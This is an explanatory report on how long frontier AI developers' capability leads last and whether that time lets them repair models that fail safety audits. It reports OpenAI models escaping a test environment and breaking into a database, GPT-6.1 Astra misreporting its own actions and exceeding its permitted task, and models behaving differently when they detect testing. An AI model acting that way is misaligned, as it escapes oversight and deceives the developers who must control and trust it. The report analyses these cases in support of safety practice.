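# Capability leads and the time they give AI developers to repair models that fail safety audits

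## How a lead could give time to repair an unsafe model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known examples in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each wants to put the strongest model on the market before the others do. Each also tests its new models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and sometimes holds one back because it does badly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason in September 2026 (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*).

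A developer's capability lead is the time a rival would need to match its current model. The developer may be able to use some of that time to work on safety. Rivals keep working while it repairs its model, but if it started far enough ahead, it may finish the repair and still release first. A one-week lead would almost certainly be too short.

The newsletter writer thezvi applied this reasoning to Anthropic after OpenAI's decision. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* argues that Anthropic has a clear edge with Claude Opus 5.5 and so "can afford" to hold off on stronger models. It suggests waiting until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI releases its next upgrade or another developer catches up. Because the wait depended on Anthropic's lead, it would have ended in mid-November with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

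### How developers make a model, and where the audits fall

The first stage is pre-training, which gives a model its general abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2024 interview that pre-training can run for months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's summary in *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Post-training follows and shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a human or automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

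The balance between the two stages has shifted since that interview. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. This probably makes repairs easier, because developers keep checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different points in training. A company whose model fails late can return to one without repeating months of pre-training. OpenAI hopes to do this with the base model under GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi.

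After training a model, a company usually lets its own employees use it, which is called internal deployment, before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

A safety audit here means any structured test of a model's behaviour, dangerous capabilities or safeguards, by the developer or outsiders, that is meant to inform a decision to train, use or release the model. Kumari describes the usual methods in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Evaluators give the model harmful or misleading requests and check its responses. Red-teamers (people whose job is to attack the system) try to get round its safeguards with role-play, false instructions and repeated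 questioning. Outside experts review some of the results, but most testing still happens inside the companies that built the models.

Traditionally companies ran these checks shortly before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' published policies and finds that they now call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, as Transformer reported in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, and the other was a stronger unreleased model. An audit timed to the public release would have come too late, since the public never had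 access to either model in that form.

Some developers have since moved safety checks to earlier stages. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model to test more and strengthen its monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei wants a law that would require companies to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

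The timing of a safety audit also affects what a developer loses by pausing when a model fails. If the model fails just before release, the product is delayed, but the company's researchers can keep using the model. If it fails before internal deployment, the researchers can't use it either, and they now rely heavily on such models. Transformer cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. Delaying internal deployment may therefore slow the work that keeps the company ahead.

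### Three kinds of failure

A model fails an audit when it falls below the standard that the developer or auditor had set for the next step. This definition covers three situations that call for different repairs.

A model that behaves exactly as intended can still be unsafe if it has a dangerous capability and lacks adequate safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Developers can make much of the repair without changing the model itself, for instance by improving misuse detection or limiting access more tightly. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the general release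 of some frontier models until its tools for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The delay need not always be long. In 2025 several developers decided they could not rule out that their new models could help novices make weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

**Bad behaviour** is a fault in the model's alignment, the degree to which it does what its developers and users intend within the limits they set. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions in some tests, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do. Filters and monitors can contain some of this behaviour, but the developer has to change the model to remove the fault, normally through more post-training.

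**Missing evidence of safety.** Nobody has shown whether the model is safe enough. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In such a case the remaining work is measurement, and the model might need no changes. It is hard to tell when that work is finished. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI and admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those industries do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

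One model can fail in more than one of these ways. The August hold came partly from a lack of evidence about alignment and partly from early signs that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

### The safety margin

Repair time is the time from a failed audit to a model that passes, including the repeat tests. It is useful to split it into the repair itself, F, and the repeat audit, A. If L is the capability lead on the day the audit fails, the safety margin M is what remains of the lead afterwards:

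M = L − (F + A)

Suppose the leading developer is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival when its model fails a safety audit. If the repair takes 6 weeks and the repeat audit takes 2, then M = 12 − (6 + 2) = 4, and the developer has a model that passes four weeks before the rival can match it. If the repaired model fails again and needs a second round of the same length, the two rounds take 16 weeks. Then M = 12 − 16 = −4, which means the rival can match the model four weeks before it passes.

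More generally, n rounds of equal length leave a margin of L − n(F + A). In the example, each round takes 8 weeks, so the 12-week lead covers only one full round. The developer's chance of keeping first place is therefore the chance that the first repair works. If that is 60% (another invented number), the company has a 40% chance of losing its place, even though its lead is one and a half times as long as the planned repair. Cutting the repeat audit to one week would not make room for a second round, since two rounds would still take 14 weeks. Comparing the lead with the time needed for one successful repair therefore understates the risk of losing first place.

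The formula treats L as a single fixed number, but there are two kinds of lead, and both can change. The development lead compares the models inside the companies, while the release lead compares the models on the market. The formula should use the development lead, because a model that its developer is holding back is not on the market, but outsiders can mostly see only the release lead. Rivals may also speed up or fail an audit of their own. Once a rival has matched the leader's model, the leader gains a few more weeks if the rival tests carefully before release, but no extra time if it skips the tests.

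A developer with a negative margin can still continue the repair for as long as it can bear the delay, but a rival will match the model before its release, and the developer will give up first place. How bad that is depends on what first place is worth. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts a willingness to delay release as part of responsible development and lists what the developer may lose by it, including customers who find it a nuisance to switch, and early access to hardware, data or talent if these become scarce. The paper also concedes that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent. Latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market, and AI development may be a race with no finish line, in which a company that loses first place one year can regain it the next.

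Even when the margin is positive, a repair uses up part of the lead. The developer in the example began with a lead of 12 weeks and ended with 4. If the repair also delayed work on its next model, and that model fails an audit too, the developer will start the second repair with a much smaller lead than it had for the first.

### The argument in five premises

The full claim is that a lead lets a developer catch an unsafe model, repair it and release it first, and that this makes the world safer. This claim depends on five premises.

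1. **The audit finds the failure in time.** "In time" means before the model can do the harm in question, which for some harms is before internal deployment. The strongest doubt is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so that a model can pass its audit and behave differently afterwards.

2. **The developer can repair the failure.** It must do so well enough for the model to pass an honest repeat audit, and without breaking something else. The strongest doubt is that training against a visible fault may teach a model to hide it, a danger that OpenAI's guidelines recognise when they keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning.

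3. **The lead exceeds the repair time.** This is the condition that M is positive, over however many rounds the repair takes. The strongest doubt is that leads are short: Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week training delay substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports.

4. **The developer chooses to spend the lead.** Having the time does not oblige a company to use it, and the same weeks would also bring in revenue. The strongest doubt is that the company pays for its caution alone, a cost that OpenAI cited after its September pause when it asked for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

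5. **Waiting makes the outcome safer.** Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used it for alignment work, could greatly reduce the risk, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (though a year or two is far more than the few weeks of a single repair). The strongest doubt is that a less careful developer or an authoritarian state may get there first in the meantime, which is one of Amodei's own reasons for opposing a full pause, according to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

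The consequences depend on which premise is false. If the first is false, the developer never learns that it has anything to repair. If only the third is false, the developer can still do the safe thing and come second. If the fourth is false, a lead of any length is useless for safety.

The size of a developer's lead also affects its willingness to use that time for repairs. Askell and colleagues observe that in a race with no finishing line, the larger the gap to second place, the less reason the leader has to trade safety for speed. A longer lead would therefore give the developer more weeks for the repair and make it more willing to use them.

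## How far ahead the leading developer is

The safety margin depends first on the capability lead, L, which nobody can observe directly. Outsiders estimate it by comparing released models' scores on public tests and then working out how long the field usually takes to improve by that much. For the leading US companies, the estimate is usually between a few weeks and a few months, but it varies a good deal with the choice of models and tests.

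### From a score gap to months

The most convenient scale for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is a poor yardstick over several years, because models eventually get nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate them. Epoch started with nearly 40 benchmarks and fits one statistical model to all the results together. In simplified form:

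expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values jointly, so a model gets a high C mainly by doing well on benchmarks that are hard for other capable models. Joint estimation also lets Epoch compare two models that were not tested on the same benchmark.

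Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary scale, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. By that rule of thumb, a model with a two-point lead can handle tasks about a third longer than its rival can.

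To turn points into months, one needs the speed of the frontier. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer (Epoch AI gives 6 points a year for models without this ability). An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found about 15 points a year. The two estimates amount to 1.17 and 1.25 points a month, so:

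lead in months = score gap ÷ points per month

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index and Anthropic's best model scored 165. At 1.25 points per month, that two-point gap is a lead of 1.6 months, and at 1.17 points per month it is 1.7 months. The lead could be as short as 0.8 months if the true gap were one point, or as long as 2.6 months if it were three.

One point is an optimistic estimate of the error in a model's score. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That is about three points on each side, or more than two and a half months. The errors of two leading models are probably somewhat correlated, because many of the same benchmarks go into both scores. The gap between them may therefore be more certain than either score, but small gaps are still hard to trust.

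First place can depend on the edition of the data, as it did for Fable 5. In June the model took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, ProPakistani reported. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in, and in one of its later tables GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. By September Fable 5 led again, by 0.8 points, though neither model had changed. Each gap was equivalent to less than a month of progress.

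The newest scores show a much larger gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. That is seven points, or about six months, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 167. Epoch's trend line was at 168 in mid-November, and 174 is at the top of the range Epoch expected for the next record.

This lead may be overstated. Epoch refitted the index between its September data and Globaia's later chart, so the 167 and the 174 may not be on quite the same scale. GPT-4's score, for example, was 126 in the first and 122 in the second. GPT-6 Astra also may not have been the closest rival. On a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the model that Fable 5.2 overtook was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November,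 as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported. Fable 5.2 still led the Artificial Analysis index after that launch, but only at its maximum setting, which uses the most computing power on each answer. One setting lower, the top models tied at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### How long first place lasts

GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at a little over three months. First place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

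Seven weeks would be too short for the eight-week repair in the earlier example. But the figure is for individual models, and a model that takes first place often replaces one from the same company. In Epoch's September data, 17 models set a new record from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5, and eight of them replaced a model from the same company. From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI's models held first place for all but 39 days, when Google's held it.

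OpenAI stayed in front by releasing one record-breaking model after another, which a company can't do while it is holding a model back for repair. A more useful figure for L is how long a model stays ahead of everything *other* companies release. The same data give this figure for the eleven models that set records from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, and let us check the conversion from points to months against what happened.

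| Model | Released | Points ahead of best rival | Implied lead (months) | Time until a rival matched it (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Dec 2024 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Mar 2025 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Apr 2025 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | Jun 2025 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Oct 2025 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
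| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Nov 2025 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Dec 2025 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Feb 2026 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Mar 2026 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Apr 2026 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The implied lead is the score gap on the day of release divided by 1.17 points a month. The median implied lead is 2.4 months, and rivals took a median of 3.4 months to match a model, so the estimate is of the right order of magnitude. But it was close to useless for any single model. Rivals closed the two largest gaps, those of o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, far sooner than the scores implied, while GPT-5.3 Codex had the smallest gap and stayed ahead for almost four months.

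The eleven cases are not independent, because one release often caught up with several models at once. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, matched four. Tiny differences in score also affect the results too much. Claude Opus 4.6 fell 0.1 points short of GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026, and counting that as a match would cut GPT-5.2 Pro's time at the top from 4.1 months to 1.8.

Even so, the last column is probably the best public evidence on whether a lead leaves enough time for a repair. Seven of the eleven models stayed ahead of their rivals for longer than eight weeks, the time needed for one round of repair and retesting in the earlier example. Only three stayed ahead for longer than the 16 weeks that two rounds would take, though GPT-5.3 Codex stayed ahead for exactly 16. A developer whose model fails an audit before release would have somewhat more time than these figures suggest, because the table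 counts from release rather than from the failed audit.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

The nearest rival sets the limit on L, but developers further back also matter, particularly if they take fewer precautions. This is clearest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw one after its release. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points in score.

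At 14 points a year, a lead of 8 points should equal nearly seven months. This can differ from the time since a closed model first reached a given score, because the best closed models improve in jumps. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, in April 2026 with a score of 151. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, but the best model on the day of Kimi's release, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 7.6 points ahead, which converts to six and a half months.

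The real gap may be larger than either method's estimate. Epoch notes some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would raise the models' scores more than their ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but this doesn't establish how far behind they are in general.

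Amodei estimated in November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). As the head of Anthropic, he sees at least his own company's unreleased models, which outsiders don't. He also has an interest in the answer, because smaller gaps make Anthropic's six-week delay look like more of a sacrifice.

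His figure for US companies fits the table above well, but his figure for China is higher than the index implies. In mid-August 2026 the highest Chinese score was 157.3, for Moonshot's Kimi K3, against 162.5 for Fable 5. That gap of 5.2 points is equivalent to a little over four months. Tuning to benchmarks and strong unreleased American models could each explain part of the difference between his figure and the index.

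The August scores also show that a single "US lead" is a rather imprecise measure. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than the best models from Google (157.1), xAI (156.2) and Meta (155.2), while Anthropic's closest competitor was OpenAI, less than a point behind. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 that month to repair a fault, it could have learned very little from the four-month gap to China about how long it would stay first.

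### Leads in particular fields

A model can be well ahead in one field and behind in another. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model with a general score of 155 performs in mathematics like a typical model with a score of 160, a difference of about four months at the current rate of progress.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could each claim to be first. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared the two companies' best models on tests run under similar conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on a benchmark of scientific work, and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Fable 5.1 led 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They were nearly tied on a test of operating a computer, with 72.9% for Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for Astra.

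Companies advertise the comparisons they win. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

Which of these leads matters depends on the kind of failure. If an audit shows that a model is too good at hacking and its safeguards are too weak, safety depends on how soon a rival will release a model with the same hacking skills. A lead in mathematics or legal work doesn't help. The commercial cost of the delay depends on the developer's lead in the fields customers pay for. A developer could be four months ahead in hacking and two weeks ahead in those fields.

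Saturation makes the leading models harder to compare, because a benchmark can't show which of two models is better when both score close to 100%. Only the hardest tests can still distinguish them. The leaders' scores have become less certain, with the 90% interval widening from 3.2 points for o3 in April 2025 to 6.4 points for Fable 5 fourteen months later. Epoch's method handles saturation better than any single test does, but it still depends on a supply of harder benchmarks.

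### Models that companies have not released

The figures so far describe the release lead. The development lead can be quite different, and sometimes a different company holds it.

Google took first place on the index on 31 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025 with a higher score. Google led among released models for 16 days, but it probably never had the better model. GPT-5.5 Pro's apparent five-month lead on the index in April 2026 has a similar explanation. That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partner organisations had been using it before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An outsider looking only at the index would have compared GPT-5.5 Pro with a weaker Anthropic model.

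Failed audits widen the gap between what the index measures and what developers have built, because the models that companies hold back are often their strongest. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra remained its best public model until mid-November, and the index did not measure how much further the company had got. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

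Safeguards can also hide some of a released model's ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's filters blocked certain test questions. Evaluators could count a blocked question as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it, and Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on about 8% of tasks. Fable 5's public score therefore partly reflects the filters and the older model. Outsiders could not independently test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

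The rate of 14 or 15 points a year may also be too low once unreleased models are counted. METR worked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and fitted one trend to the company's released and internal models. Before October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen by about 29 a year, according to Globaia's account of the study. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8 times. The figure of 29 is uncertain because the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR adds other companies' models, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

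If it is right, and if rivals have sped up as well, leads are about half as long as the usual conversion suggests. The two-point gap of September 2026 would equal 0.8 months instead of 1.7, and Fable 5.2's seven points would equal less than three months instead of six. A lead should be divided by the speed of the rival that is catching up, and the frontier's average is only a stand-in for that speed. METR measured Anthropic's internal speed, but no public source gives a similar measurement for OpenAI or Google.

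The development lead is the one that matters for a repair before release, but a developer can measure only its own unreleased model and has to guess at its rivals'. This uncertainty can also affect how hard each of them races. The public index can overstate or understate the lead because it leaves out unreleased models on both sides. Rivals matched four of the eleven record-setting models within seven weeks, including GPT-5.5 Pro, despite its apparent five-month lead. A developer that doesn't know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are would be unwise to count on much more than seven weeks.

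## Where leads come from and how rivals close them

Seven weeks is a short lead for companies that spend as much as these do. Leads stay short because rivals can buy, hire or rediscover most of what puts a developer ahead, and because spending more lengthens a lead surprisingly little.

### Computing power

Anthropic describes computing power as the most important ingredient in frontier models. The leading companies' largest data centres are now fairly close in size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Roughly one in five of the data-centre estimates is off by more than a factor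 of 1.4, so the true order could be different.

Capital spending, which pays for such sites, totaled $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 across Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Quartz (2026). An early projection for 2026 was $600 billion to $700 billion, and the companies have since raised their plans.

To see what this money buys in months, one needs the relation between compute and capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take a rough estimate of it from Epoch's data. If one developer trains with R times as much compute as another and their methods are equally good, then:

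lead in index points = 6.5 × ln(R)

Twice a rival's compute gives a lead of 4.5 points, or a little under four months at 14 points a year. A one-year lead would take 8.6 times the rival's compute, and a two-year lead 74 times. Each extra month of lead multiplies the compute needed by about 1.2.

No leading company has that kind of advantage over its nearest rival. New Carlisle has 1.26 times the power of Abilene. If Anthropic trained a model on all of New Carlisle and OpenAI trained one on all of Abilene, for the same time and with the same kind of chips, Anthropic's model would be 1.5 points ahead, a lead of five to six weeks. The real lead from a larger site is probably shorter, because data centres run many jobs at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

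The lead in compute also changes hands. Epoch AI found that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that Microsoft, Meta, and Anthropic with Amazon have each held the record. By 2028, five companies or partnerships should have sites of between 1,500 and 2,300 megawatts. The largest would have about one and a half times the power of the smallest, which by the formula gives a lead of a little over two months.

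A developer short of compute can also rent it, even from a competitor, as Anthropic does with SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. US export controls, however, restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. Anthropic, which has long supported the controls, credits them with part of the American lead in compute. If it is right, that part of the lead depends on the law, and rivals can't close it simply by spending more.

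A two-month stop does little to reduce an advantage in compute. Builders keep working on the data centres while the developer repairs the model, and at the recent rate the largest site grows by about 22% in two months. The developer can't use its chips for one training run, but it can use them for experiments or to serve customers in the meantime.

### Researchers and unpublished methods

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, list talent alongside data and compute as a scarce resource that keeps new companies out of the market. Researchers' salaries are also a large expense, making up about a third of the cost of developing a model by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

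Much of a researcher's value to a rival is what they already know. If most research compute goes to experiments, then a good part of what a developer gains from it is knowledge of which ideas work at large scale and which don't. A researcher who changes jobs can't lawfully take the code, but will remember that a method failed after a month of expensive trials, so the new employer can skip them. Patents and contracts give little protection against this, since a failed experiment leaves nothing to patent.

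This kind of knowledge probably moves around a lot. Total staff at the frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates in Cunningham and colleagues' review. When a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its employees at the end of that year are new.

Hiring alone does not seem enough to take the lead, though. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In August 2026 Meta's best model was still 7.3 points, or about six months, behind the leader on Epoch's index. This is only one case, and nobody knows how far behind Meta would have been without those hires.

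Developers can guard their methods against hackers more easily than against researchers who leave. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted computing environments to protect its "algorithmic secrets". But its researchers still have to know those secrets to do their work.

A developer that pauses for two months keeps what its researchers know if they stay. It is unclear whether a pause for safety drives them away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals become more interested in the practice once a few candidates give them this reason. If he is right, a safety delay would help with recruiting. But he gives no figures, and as head of the company he could be expected to hold this view. A researcher who mainly wants to work on the strongest model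 might well react differently.

### Revenue and user data

A better model attracts customers, their payments buy compute, and the compute trains a better model. Vipra and Korinek expected forces like these to push the market for the most capable models towards a natural monopoly, which is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. Training costs a lot and serving one more customer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

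Their paper named OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023. It also disputed a leaked memo in which a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier against competitors. Three years later both sides look partly right. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a lead over the rest seems durable. A lead over the two or three other rich developers doesn't seem to last, because these companies overtake one another every couple of months.

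The revenue loop is weaker than it looks. Frontier developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but they finance their spending largely through outside investment, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Investors can back the company in second place if they expect it to catch up. The loop is also slow, because money committed to a large new site today may not produce a working data centre until 2028.

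User data works in a similar way. Customers' requests show a developer where its model fails and supply realistic tasks for further training, so the most popular model should improve fastest. It is hard to estimate how many months of lead this adds. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates even of what developers spend on data.

A developer that released nothing for two months would lose revenue immediately. Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst cited in Willison's *Quoting Dean W. Ball*, argues that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market. The delay would affect the developer's capability lead later and less, because investors can cover the lost revenue and the next data centres are already under construction.

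### The falling cost of a given capability

A rival can match the leader's present model on a smaller budget, because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Between 2019 and 2026, the compute needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

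Estimates for recent models vary widely. The table shows five that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and how long the required compute takes to halve under each.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to halve (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 20.5 |
| Pre-training, frontier-sized models | 2.5-fold | 9.1 |
| Pre-training, all sizes together | 3-fold | 7.6 |
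| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 6.6 |
| All stages of training | 10-fold | 3.6 |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI worked on both the threefold estimate, from 2024, and the tenfold one, from 2026. The later figure is higher partly because it includes gains from post-training, but the 3.5-fold estimate includes them too, so that can't be the whole explanation. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by taking the total gain in capability, subtracting what extra compute explains, and crediting the rest to better methods. Any error in the compute figures therefore affects the estimate, and companies have disclosed little about training compute since 2024.

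The estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year fits the other evidence fairly well. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, the formula gives 6.5 × (ln 3.3 + ln 3) = 14.9 points a year, and Epoch's index has risen by 14 or 15. On these numbers, compute and better methods contribute about equally to progress.

This also gives how fast a rival with less compute catches up. A rival with half the leader's compute, and no growth in that compute, would need 7.6 months to match the leader's present model through better methods alone. If its compute also grew at the industry's rate, it would need 3.6 months. During a two-month stop, such a rival would gain about 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between the two best models in September 2026.

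Better methods don't help all rivals equally. The two lowest rows of progress in the table come from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that new methods save much more compute at frontier scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until the developer gets more compute. If reality resembles this, the falling cost of capability mostly helps the companies that already have huge data centres, and these are the leader's closest rivals.

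Rivals learn methods from published research. Researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build the market leader of 2023. Developers are more secretive now. The scaling laws for reinforcement learning, which describe how much a model improves with more of this training, remain largely unpublished. Secrecy slows rivals down, but they can run their own experiments, and a released model proves that its capabilities are achievable.

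### Distillation, open weights and theft

Rivals can also copy the model itself. Developers commonly use distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The companies allegedly held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

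The companies used the accounts to target particular skills, mainly coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning step by step, which yields examples for training a model to reason. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

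Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic uses the finding to argue that export controls work better than China's progress suggests. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the copying helped, since sixteen million answers could have saved the three companies months of work or only a few weeks.

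When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer should therefore expect rivals to start distilling a model almost as soon as it is public.

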